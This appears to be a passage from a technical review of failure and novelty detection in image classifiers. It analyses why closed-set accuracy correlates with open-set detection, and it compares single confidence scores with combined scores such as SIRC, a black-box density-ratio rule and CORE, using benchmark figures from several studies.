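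Zhang and colleagues report that these tests seriously challenge every current method. Some of the difficulty may come from labelling altered images as in-distribution, since classifiers make more errors on them. If accuracy on the in-distribution images fell to 55 per cent, a perfect failure detector that treated errors and novel inputs alike would score only 0.775.

Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label where there is no classifier whose failures matter, as in anomaly detection on unlabelled data. The same reasoning applies to some systems that do have a classifier. Suppose a biologist uses one to sort photographs from automatic cameras and wants to see every animal it wasn't trained on, so that she can add new species to the list. If the rejector also sends her deer that the classifier mistook for elk, she has less time for unknown animals, so for her purpose it is right to penalize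 the rejection of ID errors.

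## Why closed-set accuracy tracks open-set detection

Under the outlier label, a classifier that makes fewer mistakes usually gets a higher AUROC, even if its score is no better at separating correctly classified inputs from novel ones. This explains part of the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found between closed-set accuracy and open-set detection. Other proposed explanations are better calibration, where unseen classes fall among the known ones, and how strongly novel inputs activate a network's learned features. These explanations lead to different predictions about which changes to a classifier will improve detection, so experiments can help choose between them.

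### Fewer errors among the familiar inputs

As the previous section showed, the AUROC under the outlier label is a · R + (1 − a) · W, where a is accuracy, R is the AUROC for separating correctly classified ID inputs from novel inputs, and W is the AUROC for separating misclassified ID inputs from novel inputs. If accuracy rises by Δa while R and W stay the same, AUROC rises by Δa · (R − W).

Vaze and colleagues give the accuracy and AUROC after each change to their TinyImageNet training, but not R or W. If W is 0.5, a misclassified familiar image scores above a novel one half the time. Before the first change, accuracy was 0.643 and AUROC was 0.696, so R would be 0.805. The first change raised accuracy by 0.134. If R and W stayed the same, this would add 0.134 · 0.305 = 0.041 to AUROC, compared with the actual gain of 0.052. The table repeats this calculation for each step.

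| Change to training | Rise in accuracy | Rise in AUROC | Rise expected from fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs instead of 100, smoother schedule | 13.4 points | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Stronger augmentation | 2.1 points | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 600 epochs | 2.7 points | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Gradual start | none | 0.002 | none |
| Label smoothing | 1.7 points | 0.046 | 0.006 |

Fewer errors would account for about 0.06 of the total gain of 0.134, or a little under half. That share would be about two thirds if W were 0.4 and about a quarter if W were 0.6. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the images a better network newly gets right tend to be difficult, which would lower R. Still, fewer errors explain most of the gain from the first change and almost none of the gain from label smoothing.

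This effect comes entirely from the ID images, so it should be similar whatever the novel images are. A comparison by Vaze and colleagues fits this prediction. They tested the maximum logit on two networks trained on CIFAR-100, their own and a stronger one from other researchers. The stronger network's AUROC was higher by 0.054 on random noise, 0.056 on house numbers and 0.055 on CIFAR-10 images. With only two networks, these gains could be similar by coincidence, and anything else that raises the scores of familiar images would produce the same pattern.

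### Better calibration

Vaze and colleagues suggest that calibration explains the link. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited training data, the network that minimises it would therefore be perfectly calibrated. They assume that a network with a lower test error is closer to this ideal, and so better calibrated. If low confidence also indicates a new class, such a network should detect new classes better.

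The last step is the weak one, because calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes and does not constrain p_out. In the example of two classes on a line, m(x) is perfectly calibrated, but it ranks inputs almost exactly backwards when the novel class lies beyond the known ones.

Temperature scaling can test calibration separately from accuracy, because it divides all the logits by one constant, fitted on held-out data, which changes the confidence of each answer but not the answer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.2 to 1.5 per cent, while MSP's average AUROC on three kinds of novel image went from 0.8665 to 0.8681. Better calibration made almost no difference to detection, although this network was already fairly well calibrated.

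The same is true of detecting errors. Zhu and colleagues found that even a temperature chosen on the test set raised the AUROC for errors by only about 0.001 on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. A temperature chosen on validation data, as is usual, lowered it by 0.016. They also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently. On CIFAR-100 it cut the ResNet-110's calibration error from 15.0 to 5.7 per cent, but also lowered the AUROC for errors from 0.849 to 0.846.

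Some calibration methods make error detection worse. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10, with MSP as the score. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

| Training | ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| Mixup | 0.862 | 0.908 | 0.899 |
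| Label smoothing | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.828 |

Accuracy barely explains these differences. Mixup raised accuracy on all three networks. Label smoothing changed it by less than half a point, but nearly tripled the AURC on the ResNet-110, from 0.0095 to 0.0259.

Zhu and colleagues explain the harm by splitting the avoidable part of the log loss into calibration loss and grouping loss. Calibration loss measures how far a stated confidence is from the average accuracy of the inputs that receive it. Grouping loss measures how much those inputs differ from each other in their true chance of being right. A method can reduce calibration loss while increasing grouping loss. Label smoothing corrects the network's overconfidence by lowering its confidence overall, but it also moves the confidence of correct answers closer to that of wrong ones. Among inputs with a confidence of 0.95, Zhu and colleagues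 found more mixing of right and wrong answers after label smoothing than before.

Yet label smoothing gave Vaze and colleagues one of their largest gains in detecting unseen classes. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks and datasets, and one uses MSP while the other uses the maximum logit. But if label smoothing had made the classifier's confidence a better measure of its uncertainty, both tasks should have improved. Better calibration is therefore unlikely to explain the gain in novelty detection on TinyImageNet.

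### Where unseen classes land

An unseen class that shares some features with several known classes may fall between them. Chow's rule and the density-ratio rule both reject inputs there, so their rankings can coincide in this case. The example of two classes on a line shows how accuracy affects detection. Suppose a better network moves the known classes further apart while the novel class stays halfway between them. All the distributions have variance 1, and the score is the true m(x).

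| Centres of the known classes | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC, novel class halfway between | AUROC, novel class 4 units beyond one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 84.1% | 0.635 | 0.002 |
| −2 and 2 | 97.7% | 0.855 | 0.002 |
| −3 and 3 | 99.9% | 0.967 | 0.002 |

When the known classes move apart, fewer of their inputs fall between them, where the classifier makes its mistakes and where the novel inputs are. Accuracy and detection therefore improve together. If the novel class instead lies beyond one of the known classes, moving the known classes apart improves accuracy just as much but doesn't improve detection.

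The explanation therefore depends on an unseen class resembling several known classes about equally. If it resembles only one, as a viceroy butterfly resembles a monarch, the network may assign it to that class with high confidence. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. In the example, a novel class centred exactly on one of the known classes would have an AUROC of 0.5 however far apart the known classes were.

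A test can also be designed so that classification and detection differ in difficulty. Bisgin and colleagues built an ImageNet test in which the known classes are all kinds of dog and the unknown classes are semantically distant from dogs. They describe it as hard for closed-set classification and easy for open-set classification.

Packing each known class more tightly also does not necessarily improve novelty detection. Ray trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra loss term that pulls the features of each class towards their average. With CenterLoss, accuracy rose from 93.1 to 93.4 per cent, but the average AUROC for novel images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters make it harder to detect inputs between them, or distort the covariances that the detector relies on. The evidence is thin because the comparison used one random seed, and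 over five seeds the AUROC with CenterLoss varied by about 0.009, nearly as much as the difference. The detector had also trained on house-number images, and other house-number images made up one of the three test sets.

### Familiar features

The last layer of a network computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, and each feature responds to some pattern in the image, such as fur or a wheel. Each class has large positive weights on the features that distinguish it. An image of an unseen class usually has fewer of the patterns these features respond to, so it activates them weakly and all its logits tend to be low. According to the familiarity hypothesis, the maximum logit works as a novelty score because it falls when familiar features are absent, not because it responds to new ones.

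Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, tracked the length of its feature vectors, and found evidence of weak activation. Images of known and unseen classes had vectors of similar length at first, but as training continued, the vectors for known classes grew much longer than those for unseen classes. Length alone, without any class information, was a surprisingly good novelty score.

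They trace this to the loss. When the network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening the feature vector raises the logit of the right class and lowers the loss. When an image is hard, the network can lower the loss by shortening the vector, which shrinks the logits of the wrong classes. The network probably treats an image from an unseen class like a hard one, so that image gets a short vector too. They conclude that stronger classifiers should move confident inputs further from the origin while leaving uncertain ones near it. If so, accuracy and detection rise together because the training that improves classification also widens the gap in activation between the two.

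This helps to explain why the maximum logit, which reflects how strongly the familiar features responded, can beat MSP at novelty detection. It is worse at ranking errors because it ignores the second-highest logit, which matters when a photograph is familiar but ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC for errors of 0.850 for the maximum logit and 0.901 for MSP on the ResNet-110, and 0.906 and 0.931 on the WideResNet. The maximum logit still ranks errors far better than chance because hard images also tend to have short feature vectors.

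Galil and colleagues saw the same trade-off in CLIP, which can classify an image without training on ImageNet by comparing it with the name of each class. When the highest similarity was the confidence score, the best version of CLIP detected novel classes better than 96 per cent of the other classifiers they tested, but it was worse than other models at ranking its errors below its correct predictions. Applying softmax to the similarities, or training a linear classifier on CLIP's features, made it much better at this ranking but only mediocre at detecting novel classes.

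If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a system may reject an ape half hidden by a tree as novel because fewer familiar features are visible. It may also fail to detect a novel meerkat next to an ape, because the ape supplies enough familiar features for a high logit. *COSTARR* focuses on inputs with unexpected features. To classify well, the last layer gives near-zero weights to features that a class doesn't need, which removes most of their influence on the logit. Those features may be what distinguishes a novel object. If they are very strong, they can even raise the logit despite the small weights, so the system accepts the object as familiar. *COSTARR* therefore proposes using the features both before and after weighting.

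*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) also adds a second kind of evidence to the logits. Its detector handles images that show one or more objects, each with a species and an activity. One signal is the average of the objects' maximum logits, which is low if the species or the activity is unfamiliar. Another is the largest logit after averaging over all the objects. If an image contains two known species that never appeared together in training, each object has a high logit for a different class, so the largest average is only moderate. A third signal is the density of the network's activations, estimated from images without novelty. A simple classifier uses these signals to assign the image to one of six categories, including a new environment, which the logits of a familiar animal might not reveal. Fitting this classifier requires examples of known kinds of novelty.

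### Comparing 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues examined the correlation on a much larger set of networks, using eleven levels of difficulty built for each network. With MSP as the score, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC for novel classes was 0.65. A rank correlation compares the order of the networks on the two measures, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. Accuracy predicted detection better than the other properties they considered, including the number of parameters and the size of the input image. The correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.73 from the easiest level up to the ninth, but accuracy lost its predictive power on the two hardest.

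Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation between accuracy and novelty detection dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level. Some drop is expected because these networks differ less in accuracy, so having fewer errors also has a smaller effect. But the correlation between detecting novel classes and ranking ID errors rose from between 0.4 and 0.5 for all networks to between 0.54 and 0.77 for the top fifth. Among strong classifiers, then, the ability to give wrong answers low confidence predicts novelty detection with MSP better than the number of wrong answers does.

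Network size predicts open-set detection less reliably than closed-set accuracy does. Larger vision transformers and larger ResNets detected novel classes better than smaller ones of the same family, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.79. In three other families the larger networks were worse, though most families had too few members for a firm conclusion.

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one aspect of their training. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, consistently improved detection, and it helped more than the other methods at most of the harder levels. In related work, they found that it also improved the ranking of ID errors the most.

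Replacing MSP with the maximum logit made most of the 525 classifiers worse at detecting novel classes, but it improved detection for the vision transformers that were already the best, by 10.6 per cent for the strongest of them. A higher logit is therefore not an equally reliable sign of familiarity in every network, and the familiarity hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why the transformers benefit most.

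### Pre-training on the "unseen" classes

Some of the networks may have done well because they had been pre-trained on the novel classes. Galil and colleagues took their novel classes from the full ImageNet collection, and they found that pre-training on that collection improved detection and was the most helpful method at the four easiest levels. This pre-training includes labelled photographs of the novel classes, so a network may have features for them even though its final layer has no output for them. Vaze and colleagues noted the same problem with their vision transformer.

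It is hard to say how much of the advantage of the best transformers comes from this. At least one of the successful training methods that Galil and colleagues list uses no pre-training, and some other transformers trained on a similar amount of data did not do well. A designer who wants to know how a pre-trained network will handle new classes has to test it on classes that were also absent from the pre-training data, and these become harder to find as pre-training datasets grow.

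### Far novel inputs

The explanations based on geometry and familiar features mainly apply to new classes that have something in common with the known ones. They give less reason to expect a correlation for inputs that are very different from the known classes. This is consistent with the correlation being weaker on the easy ImageNet classes than on the hard ones.

Inputs that a person would find easy to reject can be harder to detect than new classes. Vaze and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 0.735 on random noise, below its 0.777 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.833 on house numbers. Training shapes the network's response to photographs of the known classes and similar images, but it doesn't determine its response to noise, which could produce short feature vectors in one network and long ones in another.

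### More accurate, but no better at detection

Earlier studies often compared networks of different types and sizes, so a larger network could be better at both tasks because it could learn more. To isolate the effect of training, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. It tests each network with 21 detectors on eight novel datasets, which range from new classes similar to those in ImageNet, through textures and plants, to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate sensor failures.

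The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among networks less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (76.2 per cent), −0.08 among networks at or above that accuracy, and 0.04 across all networks. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.08 is so close to zero that "a rise followed by no clear trend" would be a safer description.

Most of the networks in the rising part were trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. Such training lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits. The positive correlation there therefore largely reflects the difference between adversarial and ordinary training, and may not hold for other ways of improving a weak classifier.

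The networks more accurate than the baseline used newer training methods such as mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that the more aggressive of these methods compress the features and make more of them zero. The maximum logits of different images then fall within a narrower range, so those of familiar and novel images overlap more. This supports the account based on familiar features. Detection improves when familiar and novel images differ more in activation, and training can raise accuracy while shrinking that difference.

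The effect also depends on the detector. As accuracy rose above the baseline, detection performance fell sharply for ReAct and for SCALE, which rescales the network's features. It hardly fell for GEN, which uses only the classifier's outputs, or for GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. Averaging over 21 detectors hides these differences. Many of those detectors were developed on networks with ordinary training, and Krumpl and colleagues warn that they may be overfitted to it.

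This is compatible with the correlation of 0.99 or more that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets, because those networks differed in size, whereas here the size is constant and the training varies. A bigger network trained the same way is likely to be better at both tasks, while a new training recipe for the same network may improve only accuracy. EVA-02's results on Fi-ImageNet-1k also show that higher accuracy does not always make the maximum logit better at open-set detection. A team that retrains its classifier with a newer recipe should therefore measure the rejector again, even if accuracy has gone up.

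## Whether two scores beat one on mixed tests

With exact estimates of m(x) and the density ratio, the joint rule does at least as well as either score alone. Novelty scores are only approximate in practice, and a bad one can make a system reject answers that confidence alone would have kept. Only tests with both ordinary errors and novel inputs can show whether adding a second score helps.

### SIRC on 200 ImageNet classes

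Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Their nine sets of novel images ranged from similar ImageNet classes to frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise. The table gives the AUROC for ranking right answers above the network's own errors and above novel images, averaged over five training runs. The residual score measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the ID data, and ViM combines this score with energy.

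| Score | Right vs wrong ID | Right ID vs novel |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |
| Residual alone | 0.476 | 0.585 |
| SIRC: MSP and residual | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| SIRC: entropy and residual | 0.901 | 0.934 |

The residual score alone can't find errors, but SIRC uses it to help detect novelty while still detecting errors almost as well as the main score alone. With MSP as the main score, SIRC raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.982 on random noise and from 0.929 to 0.960 on textures, but on the similar ImageNet classes the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.855.

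Xia and Bouganis then varied the share of novel inputs and the relative penalty for the two kinds of mistake. MSP had the lowest risk where ordinary errors made up most of the total penalty. SIRC with entropy overtook it as novel inputs became more common or accepting them was penalized more heavily. Energy and ViM did much better than MSP when far novel images were common, but they did worse than MSP at every setting when the novel images were close to the known classes.

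### The joint rule on CIFAR-100

Narasimhan and colleagues report larger gains. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on equal numbers of ID and novel images, with a penalty of 0.75 for accepting a novel image and 0.25 for accepting a wrong answer. They plotted the total penalty divided by the number of accepted inputs against the rejection rate, and measured the area under the curve. A random ranking would give an area of at least 0.375, because half of the accepted inputs would be novel. A perfect classifier with a perfect rejector would still give 0.115, because it has to accept some novel images at low rejection rates.

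The table compares single scores with SIRC and the black-box rule. The feature sum and the residual are the two novelty scores from SIRC.

| Novel images | MSP | Maximum logit | SIRC, feature sum | Black-box, feature sum | Black-box, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.307 | 0.281 | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.205 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.324 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.323 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
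| Resized scenes | 0.388 | 0.368 | 0.385 | 0.349 | 0.321 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.316 | 0.245 | 0.264 |

The black-box rule did better than MSP, the maximum logit and SIRC on all five sets. Its area was more than a quarter smaller than MSP's on house numbers, but only about 6 per cent smaller on photographs of places.

These figures are from the published version. In the July 2023 preprint, Narasimhan and colleagues reported 0.318 for MSP and 0.295 for SIRC on house numbers, and the same 0.223 for the black-box rule. Other results changed more. On photographs of places, the black-box rule's lead over MSP fell from 0.051 in the preprint to 0.020 in the published version.

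Narasimhan and colleagues say their best rule differs significantly from the baselines on every set. The 95 per cent intervals support this for house numbers, where their best rule has 0.223 ± 0.006 and MSP has 0.307 ± 0.015. The intervals don't support it for places, where the best joint rule has 0.306 ± 0.016 and Outlier Exposure, which uses only MSP at test time, has 0.304 ± 0.006.

### Costs and shares

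The gain depends heavily on the costs and the mixture. The table gives the same measure on house numbers, where both combined methods use the feature sum as the novelty score. The cost of a wrong answer is 1 minus the cost of accepting a novel image.

| Share of novel images | Cost of accepting one | MSP | SIRC | Black-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.237 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.307 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
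| 50% | 0.9 | 0.336 | 0.300 | 0.208 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.166 | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.488 | 0.464 | 0.395 |
| 99% | 0.75 | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.722 |

The black-box rule reduces MSP's area by 7 per cent when the two errors are weighted equally, and by 38 per cent when accepting a novel image is weighted nine times as heavily as a wrong answer. The gain disappears when novel inputs are very rare or very common. If 1 per cent of inputs are novel, the task is almost pure selective classification, which MSP already handles well. If 99 per cent are novel, nearly every accepted answer is wrong whichever score is used, and even a perfect classifier and rejector would have an area of 0.708.

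The black-box rule also uses the share of novel inputs, which MSP does not need. Narasimhan and colleagues assumed they knew this share, and they report that the rule is robust to errors in it.

### Learning the ratio from a mixture

Narasimhan and colleagues also tested the version of the joint rule that learns the density ratio from an unlabelled mixture. Its results depended on the kind of novel images in the mixture. With random web images as the novel part, it got 0.187 on the resized scenes, about half of MSP's 0.388, but 0.289 on house numbers, worse than both black-box rules. When the novel part came from Open Images, a large photograph collection, it got 0.315 on house numbers, slightly worse than MSP.

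In another test, the mixture contained 10 per cent novel images from the same dataset as the test. The joint rule scored between 0.199 and 0.225 on six datasets, compared with 0.307 to 0.388 for MSP. Most of that improvement came from the novel images in the mixture. A baseline with the same training loss, which compares the network's rejection output with its largest class logit, scored between 0.220 and 0.241. Converting the output into a density ratio and applying the joint rule lowered the area by a further 0.014 to 0.021. A designer who has no sample of the novel inputs the system will face cannot expect most of the gain.

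### The same rule on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the novelty score determined whether the black-box rule helped at all. Narasimhan and colleagues used a ResNet-101 and no novel training images.

| Novel images | MSP | SIRC, residual | Black-box, feature sum | Black-box, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.257 | 0.170 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
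| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.283 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

The rule was worse than MSP on all eight sets when it used the feature sum, which had worked well on CIFAR-100. When it used the residual score, it had the lowest area of any method on five sets and was worse than MSP on the other three, most of all on ImageNet-O, where its area was 0.053 higher.

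SIRC with the same residual score had smaller gains over MSP but also smaller losses. It beat MSP on seven sets and lost by 0.002 on the eighth. In a further test with 200 ImageNet classes and 12 novel sets, SIRC with the residual score beat MSP on 11 sets and again lost by 0.002 on ImageNet-O, while the black-box rule beat MSP on seven and lost on five. On new classes similar to the known ones, the black-box rule got 0.247 and MSP 0.209. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule often does worse than SIRC when the density-ratio estimate is inaccurate.

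### Two thresholds instead of one formula

Li, Sha and colleagues keep the two scores apart. Their system accepts an input only if its novelty score and its confidence score both reach their own thresholds. To evaluate such a system, they extend F1, which balances precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly labelled. Recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. Together they give

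F1 = 2 · (accepted right answers) / (accepted inputs + ID inputs).

DS-F1 ("double scoring" F1) is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. For the six inputs at the start of this report, the best threshold on MSP alone accepts the three right answers and the meerkat, so F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. If a second score gives the meerkat a low value, the system can reject it too, and DS-F1 rises to 6/7, or 0.86.

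DS-AURC extends the risk-coverage curve in the same way. Coverage here is the share of ID inputs the system accepts. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest error rate at each coverage level and takes the area under the resulting curve. Wrong labels and accepted novel inputs count equally as errors.

Li, Sha and colleagues show why a joint measure is needed by comparing two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with ordinary training and one that also used CutMix. The CutMix network was better at separating CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits, and slightly more accurate, at 77.8 per cent against 77.3. But it was worse at ranking its own errors, with an AURC of 0.069 against 0.062 on ordinary test images. The better network therefore depends on which task is measured. When one test included both kinds of failure, the network with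 ordinary training scored better on DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

That conclusion depends on the novelty score. The example used KL matching, which compares the network's class probabilities with those typical of each class. In the full results, when KNN is the novelty score, the CutMix network has a better DS-AURC than the ordinarily trained network on far novel images (0.312 against 0.335), but still a worse one on near novel images (0.217 against 0.197).

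### What the second threshold adds

Li, Sha and colleagues combined MSP with each of 18 other scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also fine-tuned DINOv3, a much stronger network, on ImageNet and tried fewer scores with it. The table compares MSP alone with MSP plus the best second score for each measure. F1 is in per cent.

| Network and novel images | F1, MSP | DS-F1, best pair | AURC, MSP | DS-AURC, best pair |
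|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, near | 67.42 | 67.67 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, far | 57.03 | 59.16 | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet, near | 70.55 | 70.70 | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet, far | 79.05 | 79.60 | 0.098 | 0.077 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet, near | 75.42 | 76.82 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet, far | 84.38 | 85.33 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

For the two weaker networks, the second score adds almost nothing to F1 on near novel images and somewhat more on far ones. Part of the 2.1-point gain on far images for CIFAR-100 arises because MSP is a weak baseline there. ReAct alone reaches 58.03, so using two scores beats the best single score by 1.1 points. The gain in DS-AURC is larger, and on DINOv3 it is substantial even for near images.

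All these gains are optimistic, because DS-F1 and DS-AURC choose their thresholds on the test set. Two scores can always match one if the second threshold is set so low that it rejects nothing. Li, Sha and colleagues prove that adding a second score therefore can't make either measure worse, so even a useless score would look harmless. A real system has to fix both thresholds in advance, and a badly placed second threshold does make its results worse.

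One set of their figures also conflicts with this guarantee. Since an input must pass both thresholds, swapping the roles of the two scores should not change the result. Yet with near novel images on CIFAR-100, DS-F1 is 67.46 when MSP measures confidence and ViM measures novelty, but 47.25 when they swap roles, far below the 67.42 that MSP reaches alone. This suggests a fault in the threshold search or in how the code handles one of the scores, so small differences in these results deserve caution.

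### Thresholds fixed in advance

One experiment by Li, Sha and colleagues comes closer to real use. They used ReAct as the novelty score, chose thresholds on held-out CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, and applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Thresholds chosen on | Measured on | MSP | ReAct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
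| Validation data | validation data | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Validation data | test data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test data | test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

When the thresholds came from different novel images, two scores still beat ReAct alone by 1.1 points and MSP alone by 1.6. But the pair lost 5.9 points by using validation thresholds, far more than the second score added, while MSP lost 2.8. The best MSP threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation data and 0.371 on the test data, so the system rejected many answers it should have kept. These results come from one network and one change of novel data, so they are weak evidence for a general advantage of 1 point.

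F1 is low in this experiment because novel images greatly outnumber ID ones. If there were equal numbers of each, a system that accepted every image would have an F1 of about 52 per cent, given the network's accuracy of 77 per cent. MSP's best possible F1 of 27.2 per cent implies at least 3.7 novel images for every ID one.

### Why the two papers disagree

Narasimhan and colleagues found large gains for their black-box rule on CIFAR-100, but Li, Sha and colleagues found almost none for the same rule. With the feature sum as the novelty score, the rule's AURC on near images was 0.2026, the same as MSP's. With the residual score, it was 0.199 on near images and 0.357 on far ones, where MSP's was 0.368. On ImageNet with DeiT-B, both versions did slightly worse than MSP.

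The costs assigned to mistakes explain part of the difference. Li, Sha and colleagues count both kinds of mistake equally, and at equal costs the rule's advantage on house numbers in the other paper falls from 27 to 7 per cent. The share of novel images also matters because it changes how much any score can gain. The two papers define coverage differently, so their areas are not directly comparable.

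The base classifiers also differed greatly, and a second score has more to add when the first one misses more. For the tests with an unlabelled mixture, Narasimhan and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training images and used the other half in the mixture. Their result with 1 per cent novel images implies an AURC above 0.2 for ordinary errors, whereas the ResNet-18 of Li, Sha and colleagues has 0.062. The weaker network's MSP was also poor at novelty detection, with an AUROC of 0.629 on house numbers in the earlier comparison of discriminators. MSP on the ResNet-18 averages 0.793 on far images.

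The black-box rule probably matches MSP so closely because of the scale of the novelty score, S. The rule adds a term proportional to 1/S. In Xia and Bouganis's plots for a ResNet-50, the feature sum runs from roughly 200 to 800, so 1/S is at most about 0.005. At equal costs, a term that small can change the order of inputs only where their confidence is nearly the same. SIRC avoids this problem by rescaling S. In the tests by Li, Sha and colleagues, it lowered AURC on CIFAR-100, to between 0.350 and 0.355 on far images. On ImageNet with DeiT-B, however, every version of SIRC was worse than MSP, so its consistent gains on convolutional networks did not carry over to this transformer.

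### A second score or a better network

The same experiments let us compare adding a second score with following the advice to improve the classifier first. SURE+, a training recipe from Li, Sha and colleagues, combines blended training images, a search for flat minima and a running average of the network's weights. On CIFAR-100 it raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 77.3 to 81.7 per cent. With MSP alone, the retrained network reached an F1 of 70.67 on near novel images and 61.35 on far ones. The ordinary network with its best second score reached 67.67 and 59.16.

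Better training therefore did more than a second score, which supports Vaze and colleagues, but a second score still helped on far images. Adding KNN to the retrained network lowered AURC from 0.314 to 0.253, and adding GRAM raised F1 from 61.35 to 64.76. On near images, the best second score added only 0.09 points of F1. Some of the far-image gain may come from the training recipe itself, because it blends texture images into the training data and textures are one of the four far test sets.

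### New combined scores and ordinary errors

A combined score can be designed for novelty detection alone, as in *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026). *CORE* splits a network's feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weights, which determines that class's logit, and a residual at right angles to them, which has no effect on that logit. For each class, it averages the residuals of the training images to get a typical direction. One score is the cosine of the angle between a new input's residual and the typical direction for its predicted class. The other is energy. *CORE* standardises both scores on ID data and adds them.

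CORE, which combines energy with a residual score, had an average AUROC of 0.849 for novelty detection across five combinations of network and dataset, the highest of 17 methods. Energy alone averaged 0.806 and the residual score alone 0.813. The gain over energy was largest on the Swin transformer for ImageNet, where AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.907. On the hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, it rose from 0.791 to 0.831. But with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, CORE detected CIFAR-10 images less well than energy alone (0.774 against 0.792). Li, Sha and colleagues similarly found that adding a second score helped on near images for DINOv3 but hardly at all for the ResNet-18.

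Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail almost independently because they come from orthogonal parts of the feature vector. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee statistical independence, and the team measured correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the scores, though these are much lower than the 0.75 they found for one rival combination.

Yang and colleagues' main comparisons use only the outlier label, so they can't show whether CORE would help with both kinds of failure. Its energy component is a reason for doubt, because energy ranked errors worse than MSP did in every network that Zhu and colleagues tested. The residual component might help, though. If the network labels a blurred ape "bear", the image's residual may not match that of a typical bear, and the low score would help to reject the wrong answer. A test with the failure label would settle this, and it could also try MSP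 in place of energy. Yang and colleagues did try that for novelty detection, and adding the residual score improved on MSP alone in all five settings.
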